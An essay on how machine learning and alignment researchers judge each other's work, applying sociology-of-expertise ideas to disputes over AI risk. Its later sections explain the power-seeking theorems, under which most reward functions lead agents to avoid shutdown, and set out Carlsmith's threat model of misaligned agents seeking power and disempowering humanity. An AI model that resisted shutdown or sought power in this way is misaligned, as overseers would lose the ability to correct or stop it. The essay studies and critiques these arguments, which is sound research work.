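# How machine learning and alignment researchers judge each other's work

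## How experts judge work they do not do themselves

Machine learning researchers build and study computer systems that learn from data. AI alignment researchers work on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. The two communities overlap, but many machine learning researchers dismiss the alignment community's arguments and theory, and some alignment theorists, who work mainly by argument and mathematics, dismiss experiments on trained models. Funders, reviewers, students and other readers regularly encounter these judgments and have to decide how much weight to give them.

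When a respected machine learning researcher calls an alignment argument worthless, a listener cannot tell why from the verdict alone. The argument might be that a very capable AI system would resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. The researcher may have read the argument closely and found a false step. But people also call an argument worthless when it resembles others that led nowhere, when colleagues they trust have said so, or when they would rather the public did not associate their field with it.

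In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University set out a table of the abilities experts use to judge work they do not do themselves. Their terms make it easier to say what a judgment is based on.

### The two communities

The machine learning community publishes mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where other researchers review each submission. A typical paper proposes a method, or examines an existing one, and reports measurements. The community also has its own theorists, who prove theorems about what a system can learn and from how much data, so a preference for experiments does not by itself distinguish it from the alignment community.

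Many people belong to both the machine learning and alignment communities. They run experiments on trained models, publish at the same conferences and work for the same companies. Researchers working on alignment contributed much to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and is now ordinary practice in machine learning.

Some alignment theorists do agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making. The organisation most associated with agent foundations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Outside academics reviewed its papers in 2016. Other theorists argue for general theses such as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, including resources and continued operation. The argument about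 switching off is one example. Much of this work appears as essays and reports on the web and never goes through a conference.

A machine learning researcher who dismisses "alignment" may be thinking only of the theorists, and may work every week with a method that alignment researchers helped develop.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and Evans treat expertise as something people really have, whatever title others give them. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) explain in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian parliamentarians, that relevant experience therefore counts for more than certificates. People gain that experience by spending time with those who already have it, because much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and some of it can't be written down.

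Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as training a large model or proving a theorem in decision theory. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's technical language without the ability to do its work. People gain it by spending time among the field's practitioners.

In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) describes spending more than 40 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. By the late 1990s he could hold fluent technical conversations with them, although he had never built their apparatus, done their calculations or helped write their papers.

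*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 that shows how far such fluency reaches. Collins, drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist, was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project. Collins held that Barish could not confidently build detectors with arms 4 kilometres long before doing more fundamental research on noise, because the work on a 40-metre prototype had not settled enough. Barish answered that the prototype already measured displacement nearly as finely as the big machines would need to, and that the longer arms were a matter of engineering. Collins understood the dispute well enough to raise a serious objection, but Barish's confidence proved justified when LIGO reached its design sensitivity in 2005.

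Collins argues that people without the practical skill can have a say, based on watching what experts do in meetings. Members of technical committees discuss the results of experiments without running any there. Peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact technique they are reviewing. Inside a large physics project, each specialist masters one or two techniques and depends on conversation for the rest.

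Collins and Evans have tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions two hidden people, one who has a certain ability or experience and one who is pretending to have it. They asked blind people, who have spent their lives hearing sighted people talk, to pass as sighted. They expected to find a point where the pretence broke down, but they did not find one. Collins took a similar test himself, answering written questions about gravitational waves, with physicists as the judges. Because these games test conversation, passing one shows that a person can follow and discuss the work, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch an error in a new proof or notice that an experiment was badly designed.

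Reading alone gives less than either kind of expertise. Collins and Evans call the result primary source knowledge, and Thomas and Buckmaster describe two ways it misleads people. Technical papers are hard, so anyone who gets through them feels they have mastered the subject when they have not. A reader who has no contact with the researchers also does not know which papers matter. Collins points out that everyone in a field ignores some published papers that look just like the others in the journal. A machine learning researcher who has read two alignment essays is in this position, and so is an alignment theorist who reads experimental papers but knows no one who writes them.

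### Judging people and judging their work

Meta-expertise is the ability to judge other people's expertise or its products. Collins and Evans listed five kinds and grouped them by what the judge draws on.

External meta-expertise relies on social judgement. A listener who knows no physics can notice that a speaker keeps changing his story or stands to profit from the conclusion. People who have lived beside a nuclear plant for years and remember times when its spokesmen were not fully open have good reason to doubt new reassurances.

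A judge with internal meta-expertise has some technical understanding of the subject and uses it to assess the work. When a machine learning researcher calls an alignment argument worthless, listeners usually assume the verdict rests on such understanding, and they take it seriously for that reason.

Technical connoisseurship is one internal meta-expertise. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reader's notes on the book, quotes its definition as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". Tiling is the usual example. An architect who has never laid a tile can still judge whether a tiler has done a bathroom properly, because the architect has seen many tiled walls, has heard builders and clients complain about some of them, and knows what the trade accepts as a good job. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, a book chapter on this line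 of research, gives the example of an art critic who is not an artist.

Somebody who has chaired conference committees for 15 years can often tell a strong paper from a weak one in a subfield where she has never worked, because she has read hundreds of papers and seen what became of them. Seeing the outcomes matters as much as reading the papers. Without it, she would have little more than preferences. She gets little such feedback on arguments about AI systems more capable than any that exist, whichever community she comes from.

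Downward discrimination means using one's own technical understanding, even if it is limited, to recognise someone who understands less. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) describes a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. A listener who knows a little general science can see the mistake without training in plant genetics, because a marker in a laboratory test does not multiply with the plants that farmers later grow.

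Referred expertise, the last type in the internal group, is experience in one field that a person applies to another, as when a physicist runs a telescope project.

Experts also use social clues, such as reputation and venue, to decide which of each other's technical claims to take seriously. Collins and colleagues call this domain-specific discrimination. It is easy to miss because it happens in the middle of technical work. Among gravitational-wave physicists, the clues included an experimenter's honesty in earlier collaborations, previous failures, the size and prestige of their university, their style of presenting results, and even their nationality.

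Physicists need clues of some kind, even though some of these look like prejudice. To tell whether a new detector works, they need to know whether there is a signal for it to find, which they can only learn from a detector that works. When two groups disagree, each can say that the other ran its experiment badly. Physicists get out of this circle partly by deciding whose skill they trust.

Clues such as the laboratory a result comes from or its acceptance at ICML are useful to machine learning researchers because they have learned over years how well each one predicts good work. An alignment essay on a web forum has none of these clues, so researchers who rely on them take it for the work of a crank before reading it. They have some reason to, since cranks do post on web forums. But they learned this habit from machine learning papers, and it may work much worse on anything else.

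### Why direction matters

Internal meta-expertise is reliable only for judging people who know less about the subject than the judge does. The reader's notes on the 2007 book call it "down-directional", whereas social judgement can be applied to anybody. To recognise a mistake, a judge has to know the thing the other person got wrong, and someone who knows more about the subject usually does. A strong chess player can tell that a beginner who loses a queen has blundered, but a beginner who sees a grandmaster give up a queen cannot tell whether it is a blunder or the start of a winning attack.

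Researchers judging work more advanced than their own have trouble telling errors from things they don't understand. They may reject sound work as nonsense, or accept nonsense because it has equations in it and the author seems sure. They get little warning of either mistake, because a bad argument and an argument they have failed to follow can feel very similar.

When machine learning and alignment researchers judge each other's work, they are mostly specialists judging a different specialty. *Forensic Anthropology as a Discipline* reproduces a remark by Collins that scientists tend to have interactional expertise in "cognate specialisms", meaning related ones. They gain that expertise through shared seminars, shared students and years of reviewing each other's papers, not through seniority in their own field. A researcher who has trained neural networks for 30 years but has never discussed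 research with a decision theorist has contributory expertise in machine learning and not even interactional expertise in decision theory.

It is risky for experts to judge work outside their specialty because they do not look like beginners, to themselves or to anyone else. They speak with the confidence they earned in their own specialty and apply its standards. Asking for an experiment makes good sense with a new training method but very little with a theorem. Alignment theorists make the reverse mistake when they dismiss a careful measurement because it comes without a proof.

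### The 2016 revision

Nine years after the book, Collins and colleagues revised the scheme, and three of their changes bear on how researchers judge each other.

They shifted the meaning of technical connoisseurship towards the users of a technology. Drivers and computer owners influence the design of cars and computers through what they like and how they use them, so their preferences help define a good car or computer. The group entitled to judge can then be very large, though it stays small in a dispute over an esoteric technical point. An alignment theorem has no users whose preferences help define a good theorem, so the 2007 meaning, with its example of the architect and tiles, is still the one that fits research papers.

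Downward discrimination became a way to set a minimum level. People in a technical discussion use it to decide that a claim is not worth investigating, and they can do so outside their core expertise. Many dismissals of alignment work are judgments of this kind, which limits what they show. If a machine learning researcher shows that an essay misdescribes how training changes a neural network, the author falls below the minimum level for any claim that depends on training. But the essay may contain other claims that don't involve training, and the minimum level doesn't rank the people above it.

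The third change concerns peer review, which the reader's notes list as an example of downward discrimination. In 2016 Collins and colleagues described peer reviewers as primarily interactional experts who also contribute to the field, though they admitted that they still could not say exactly where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins. If reviewers judge through fluency rather than downward, an editor should look for someone who has spent time with the people who do this work instead of someone senior to the author.

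Even then, Collins and colleagues think that a purely interactional expert, an outsider who is fluent in the field, should often not hold the decision-making power that belongs to the scientists who carry the responsibility.

Collins and Evans drew up their table for public decisions about technology, where citizens, officials and scientists disagree about matters such as vaccines or contaminated farmland. Applying its terms to machine learning and alignment, two neighbouring research fields that judge each other, extends them beyond that purpose. Contributory and interactional expertise still apply fairly well, since Collins developed them among specialists in physics. Downward discrimination fits less well, because the protester with the radioactive crops was far below the minimum level of expertise, while alignment researchers often have the same degrees as their critics.

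### Neighbours and borders

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, asked how scientists keep common standards when nobody is in charge of them and nobody understands more than a small part of science. He answered that each scientist can judge work close to his own, and that these areas overlap. A physicist can assess some chemistry, and a chemist some biology. Standards spread from one area to the next through the people who belong to both. A passage published by Mars Hill Audio describes the same arrangement, in which each scientist knows his own field and enough about adjacent ones to judge the standard of work there.

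Polanyi thought scientists need to disregard some claims without testing them, because otherwise cranks and bunglers would swamp the journals. He recalled a 1947 paper in which Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire released energies far greater than accepted physics could explain. The physicists Polanyi asked found no fault in the experiment, but they did not believe the result, and none thought it worthwhile to repeat the work.

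This example only partly supports a machine learning researcher who ignores an alignment argument without finding the error in it. The physicists were judging a claim about atoms, and their sense of what was plausible came from decades of results about atoms. The researcher's sense of what is plausible comes from the models he and his colleagues have trained, so it applies to claims about similar models. The two sides disagree partly about how well it applies to claims about much more capable systems, or about ideal agents that nobody has built.

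On Polanyi's account, the most useful judges of alignment theory would be people whose work overlaps with it. These are alignment researchers who also publish in machine learning, as well as logicians, decision theorists and philosophers, whose subjects are closer to agent foundations than neural network training is. If few such people exist, or if they never read work from the neighboring field, standards do not spread from one field to the next.

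Verdicts from outside a field are unreliable, but they are worth having because people who work in or near the field may all share the same mistake. Collins allows that a person can be an expert in astrology, since his definition of expertise requires fluency in a community's ways but not true beliefs. Astrologers in neighbouring specialties could therefore approve of each other's charts. A community that accepted verdicts only from people already steeped in its work would never hear that the work rested on a mistake, and critics sometimes suspect that alignment theory has this problem.

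Outsiders may also have motives that have little to do with the work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Thomas Gieryn (1983) treated the philosophical problem of what separates science from other activities as a practical matter for scientists. Drawing this line, which he called boundary-work, brings them intellectual authority and careers, denies both to people they call pseudoscientists, and helps keep politicians out of their research.

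Gieryn also noticed that scientists describe science differently depending on which rival they are contrasting it with. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer, stressed its practical and empirical side when he contrasted it with religion, but stressed theory and the disinterested search for knowledge when he contrasted it with the work of engineers and mechanics. In disputes between machine learning and alignment, a machine learning researcher can similarly say that real science tests its claims, and an alignment theorist can say that real science understands a thing before building it.

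Boundary-keeping means drawing the line around a field in ways that protect its standing, whether or not the excluded work has merit. Astronomers who keep astrologers out of their journals protect astronomy's reputation, and they are also right about astrology. When a critic has a stake in where the line falls, there is reason to look for the technical grounds for the verdict, but the verdict may still be correct.

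### When there is no single scale

Judging "downward" makes sense only if the judge and the person judged can be ranked on one scale of skill. A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) objected that the book's scheme works when one specialty is plainly relevant to a problem and much less well when several compete. The reviewer's example was the litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that thousands of plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. Courts had to decide which kinds of expertise to admit, among them epidemiology, animal experiments and structural chemistry, though epidemiologists and chemists can't be ranked on one scale.

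Collins and colleagues later named this problem but did not fully solve it. The target expertise is the set of technical skills that a question calls for, and it changes with how people phrase the question. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, government scientists treated fallout on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, as a question about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation. The local sheep farmers had nothing to add to that question. If the scientists had asked about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been among the experts.

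Collins and colleagues do not trust any single group to choose the description. They point out that lay people and politicians misjudged the experts in the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, as scientists did in the case of the sheep farmers. They would give the task to experts from the field together with social scientists who understand its content. In a dispute between machine learning and alignment researchers, this leaves open which field the experts should come from.

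The argument about switching off has the same difficulty. One part concerns what an ideal agent with a fixed goal would do, and a decision theorist can see mistakes there that a machine learning researcher would miss. Another part concerns whether training produces systems that resemble such an agent, which a machine learning researcher is better placed to judge. If each treats the part they know best as the whole argument, the machine learning researcher will conclude that theorists know too little about training, and the theorist will conclude that machine learning researchers confuse an ideal agent with a chatbot. Both criticisms may be correct, but each addresses only part of the argument.

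## Separating the claims in a piece of alignment work

A single alignment paper can contain a theorem, an argument about what the theorem means for real systems, and a prediction about the next 20 years. A critic who calls the paper wrong may have found a fault in only one of these, and may be qualified to judge only one. A reader therefore has to find out which claim the critic is disputing before asking whether the critic is qualified to judge it.

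### Five kinds of claim

Anyone with the right mathematics can check whether a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, whatever they think about AI. Many machine learning researchers know enough probability and linear algebra to check a theorem about agents that learn, but fewer could check much of the work in agent foundations. Rice and Manheim (2022) mention two results from that field in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In Löbian cooperation, programs that can read each other's code cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Checking either result requires mathematical logic, which a machine learning degree rarely covers.

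An experimental result reports what happened when somebody trained or tested a model. Machine learning researchers have the expertise to judge it, and usually more than anyone else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A machine learning researcher can judge whether the training environments were varied enough and whether the effect would appear again in a second training run. The experiment alone does not establish the separate claim that a far more capable system would go wrong in the same way.

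A conceptual argument goes from premises to a conclusion in ordinary language, without a proof or an experiment. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known example. Philosophers have the most practice at finding hidden premises and words that change their meaning halfway through. Most machine learning researchers have no training in this, but they may know that a premise about neural networks is false, which is enough to defeat an argument that depends on it.

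Carlsmith discusses the objection that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will not share that history. Assessing it takes both skills. He replies that some versions miss the argument, which is based on the usefulness of power and not on any likeness between AI systems and humans. Seeing this takes careful reading but no knowledge of machine learning. He thinks a stronger version is possible, in which evolution involved no effort to prevent power-seeking, and developers who make that effort may find it fairly easy. Judging that version takes knowledge of how training works.

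Forecasts are claims about whether and when something will happen. No discipline trains people to predict the effects of technology that does not exist yet. Machine learning researchers know current systems well, which helps most with forecasts about similar systems over a year or two. Longer-term forecasts also depend on investment, law and rivalry between states, and machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of these.

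The last kind of claim is that a research programme will help. Rice and Manheim found four different arguments for highly reliable agent designs, MIRI's name for a programme that covers much of agent foundations:

- The work improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the most important work to do.
- Researchers are confused about what agents are, and they have no hope of aligning advanced systems until they are less confused.
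- The work could produce a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
- The work could produce a theory precise enough to predict what any AI system will do, including one that somebody else built by ordinary machine learning.

Supporters have sometimes used more than one of these, or left it unclear which they meant. A critic who says that companies will never build AI from the ground up has answered only the third. Judging such a claim requires knowledge of the programme, knowledge of how companies build AI and some experience of how research pays off. An ordinary machine learning researcher has the last two, at least for their own field. Finding someone with all three is hard because, as Rice and Manheim observe, no related academic discipline has fully evaluated this work.

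### Deciding which skills a question needs

Collins and colleagues call the choice of relevant skills "technical formulation". They distinguish it from "political framing", in which officials and citizens decide which questions to ask and how much each one matters. For example, a foundation's board can decide that it wants to reduce the risk from advanced AI, but working out which specialists can tell whether a project would do that is a technical matter.

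Experts get technical formulation wrong too. Government scientists defined the relevant experts too narrowly when they left out the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Collins and colleagues regard this as a technical mistake because they assume nobody wanted the sheep to stay radioactive.

A funder makes the same mistake if it sends a proposal on Löbian cooperation to three professors of deep learning because it is "about AI". They will comment on what they recognise, perhaps the lack of experiments, and nobody will check the proofs. If the funder sends an experimental proposal only to alignment theorists, it may get long comments on the definition of a goal and none on the choice of controls.

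### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat other diseases, and when medical studies did not find these effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling to introduce the general problem of epistemic trespassers, who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not.

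According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack one or both. A machine learning theorist judging a paper on decision theory may have the mathematical skill but not know what decision theorists have already tried. An alignment theorist may have read every experiment on deception in language models and still miss that a result depends on the wording of one prompt.

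Pauling's trespass was easy to spot, but most are harder because they happen on questions that belong to several fields at once, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions. For example, explaining the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in only one of those fields who answers confidently lacks evidence or skills that the answer depends on.

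Trespassers sometimes have the good excuse of knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people reasonably think about astrology. Ballantyne accepts this excuse but thinks people use it too easily, because finding out that a field is worthless takes work. Other trespassers, who believe their own evidence settles the question, need to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

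He expects one of the most common excuses to be that skills carry over from one field to another. In over a century of research, psychologists have found that skills carry over less well the more the new setting differs from the old one. In a 1991 study, Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school students conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in America did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. Logicians and decision theorists who read agent foundations work are probably in a similar position to the historians of other subjects.

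People also apply skills where they don't fit. Researchers once included this question in a set of school mathematics problems: "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship ..." About three quarters of the children gave a number. A machine learning researcher who asks for a benchmark score in a paper that contains only a proof makes a similar mistake, as does an alignment theorist who treats every trained network as if it were maximising something.

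Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually learn the other field or lower their confidence, though he does not say by how much. They can also answer a narrower question, make a conditional claim ("if the other field shows this, then that follows"), or work with someone in the other field who can test their answer. He objects to confident answers from trespassers, not to people investigating questions outside their field.

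### AI risk as a question for several fields

Carlsmith's argument shows how many fields the question of AI risk involves. As Thorstad sets it out, the argument has six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | Machine learning, computer engineering |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Economics, politics |
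| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Machine learning, philosophy |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | Decision theory, machine learning |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | Security, political science |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | Ethics |

Even the last premise, that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, can be disputed. Some philosophers deny that creating people who would otherwise not exist makes the world better, so they need not accept it.

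Nobody is an expert on all six rows. An alignment theorist who confidently asserts the conclusion is relying on at least four or five fields he does not work in, because the conclusion needs every premise. A machine learning researcher who refutes one premise about training has refuted the argument without leaving her own field. But if she then says that advanced AI poses no serious risk, she is also going beyond her expertise, because there may be other arguments for serious risk that don't use that premise.

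### Instrumental convergence

The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, an idea that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Even if we know nothing about an agent's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, we can predict some of what it will do if we know it is good at choosing means. An agent needs to survive whether it wants to fetch coffee or make paperclips. The paperclip maker also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Money, information and computing power are useful for nearly any goal. Most of these means are forms of power, so people often shorten the thesis to "AI agents will seek power".

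Thorstad argues that the short version of the power-seeking argument combines three claims of very different strength: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

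### The power-seeking theorems

Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and others had this dispute in public in 2019. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to formalize it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which NeurIPS published in 2021.

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, such as the positions in a game. Each action moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

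Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and ask what optimal policies look like as the reward function varies. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent there could do well on a wide range of goals.

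A small example shows how the theorems work. An agent can either go to end state A or enter a room where it can choose among end states B, C and D. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The agent stays in its end state forever, so with γ = 1 the optimal policy leads to the end state with the largest reward.

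Ties have probability zero because the distribution is continuous. The four rewards come independently from the same distribution, so each has the same chance, 1/4, of being the largest. The first action is optimal only when A has the largest reward, and therefore

P(second action is optimal) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Integration gives the same answer. If A's reward is x, the other three are all below it with probability x³, which averages 1/4 over the interval from 0 to 1. With n end states behind the second action, the probability that it leads to the highest reward is n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 99.

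The theorems count reassignments of rewards, so they do not need random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. The largest goes to A in 6 of them and to an outcome reached through the second action in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then under certain conditions, for any reward function, at least as many reassignments of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. "Most reward functions" in their paper means this kind of majority.

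Now let A stand for shutdown. The usual model represents shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, while an agent that stays on can still reach many other outcomes. For most reward functions, policies that maximise long-run average reward therefore avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

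### What the proof settles

Mathematicians can check the proof, and so can machine learning researchers who know reinforcement learning theory. The proof is also less circular than it may look. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, going north gives the agent more power than going north-east, but is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

The proof does not show whether real shutdown resembles state A. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorems, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. In the small example, if the first action led to a choice among nine harmless end states instead of one, it would be optimal with probability 9/12, or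 3/4, reversing the odds.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. Similarly, if the agent in the original example regards B, C and D as interchangeable, the three always have equal rewards, and the second action is optimal only half the time. The mathematics still holds, but the objection means the conclusion about shutdown depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

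Tarsney defends part of the thesis in a more general setting, using decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. He concludes that power is in a real sense a convergent goal, but that this fact often has little predictive value, since many options can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. The fact is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

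### From optimal policies to trained ones

The neural networks that companies train and deploy are not optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. Two later papers try to address this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with retargetability, meaning that a change to a decision procedure's settings, such as its goal, can change where it ends up. A procedure that picks the best of a few random plans is far from optimal, but if most of the outcomes it could reach lie beyond the second action, most of its possible goals will lead it to take that action.

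Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. If the agent never faced a choice about shutting down, goals that differ only in how much they value shutdown fit the training equally well. Assuming the agent has learned one of the goals that fit, and with some further simplifications, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it first faces the choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cautions that this kind of assumption replaces one idealisation with another. The paper also treats it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all.

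Judging this step requires knowing what training does to a network. The figure of 3/4 comes from treating every assignment of rewards as equally likely, but developers do not pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad argues by analogy that although there are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, it does not follow that a decent person came close to being someone who would rob her.

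Thorstad, a philosopher, offers weaker evidence of his own about trained systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A machine learning researcher would point out that a model's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't reliably predict what it will do during a long task with real tools, and that the behaviour of recent models in such tasks is better evidence.

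Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems, has made the sharpest criticism of extending them to trained policies. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a web post presenting the early results. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of the role of rewards.

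In another essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes what many people assume, that a smart system trained with rewards will aim at getting reward. In the methods he has in mind, the reward adjusts the network during training, making the actions that led to it more likely. The resulting network may pursue something else, or nothing in particular. If so, a theorem about policies that maximise reward does not directly describe it.

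One objection is that Turner's essay covers the wrong methods. In September 2023 Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the network directly and do not plan with a model of the world. According to the objection, a system that does plan with such a model will choose actions for the reward it expects, and a language model may have learned to plan this way from human writing. Other readers accept much of Turner's criticism but keep the rule of thumb that trained models get high reward. In his note on the theorems, Turner mentions that his work with Tadepalli moved away from optimal policies and treated rewards more realistically.

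All of them are arguing about what training does, and checking the proof cannot settle that. Quoting Turner's "practically irrelevant" to show that the theorems are false misreads him, since the same sentence calls the technical claims correct. It is also a mistake to cite publication at NeurIPS as evidence that trained systems will resist shutdown.

### The forecast

Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorems in one passage, which they label a conjecture. They expect that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will gather resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

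A forecast of disaster requires much more. Thorstad points out that an agent can avoid being switched off without wanting to rule anyone. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to deal with. For the disaster to happen, developers would have to build agents that plan far ahead and give them the chance to take control, and their overseers would have to fail to stop them in time.

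No single field covers the question of whether AI systems will take power from people. A reinforcement learning expert who has checked every line of the proof can say with authority that most reward functions favour the second action. But that expert knows one part of the broader question well and, like an alignment theorist, is guessing about much of the rest.

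## Finding out whether the judge has engaged with the work

Someone can have the skills to evaluate a claim and still know almost nothing about it. A reinforcement learning researcher could follow the power-seeking theorems fairly easily but may never have opened the paper. In that case, the researcher's opinion of it comes from a colleague's remark or a general impression of people who worry about AI. Before giving weight to a verdict, a reader should find out whether the judge has read the work or at least knows its ideas.

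### How well researchers know alignment ideas

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. The 111 who answered rated how well they knew four alignment terms and four machine learning terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

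| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals seeking the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
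| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures for learning from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling many variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |

So 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had at most heard of instrumental convergence. These figures are safer to quote than the one in the abstract, where Field writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. If 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

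People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation is the textbook description of what most machine learning researchers do when they train a model, yet 43% of the respondents barely recognised the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. A researcher who doesn't recognise that term may still have thought about the idea many times.

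Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. Field's occupation percentages fit 86 answers, which would mean eight people. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. They knew more alignment terms than the other respondents but somewhat less machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields. A sample this small is only weak evidence about alignment researchers in general, but it is still a reason to ask an alignment researcher who dismisses an experiment the same question about background knowledge.

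### Does unfamiliarity cause dismissal?

The respondents who knew least about alignment were also the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

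Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But scepticism and unfamiliarity would also be correlated if people who find the ideas implausible don't bother to study them, just as most people reject astrology without learning its vocabulary.

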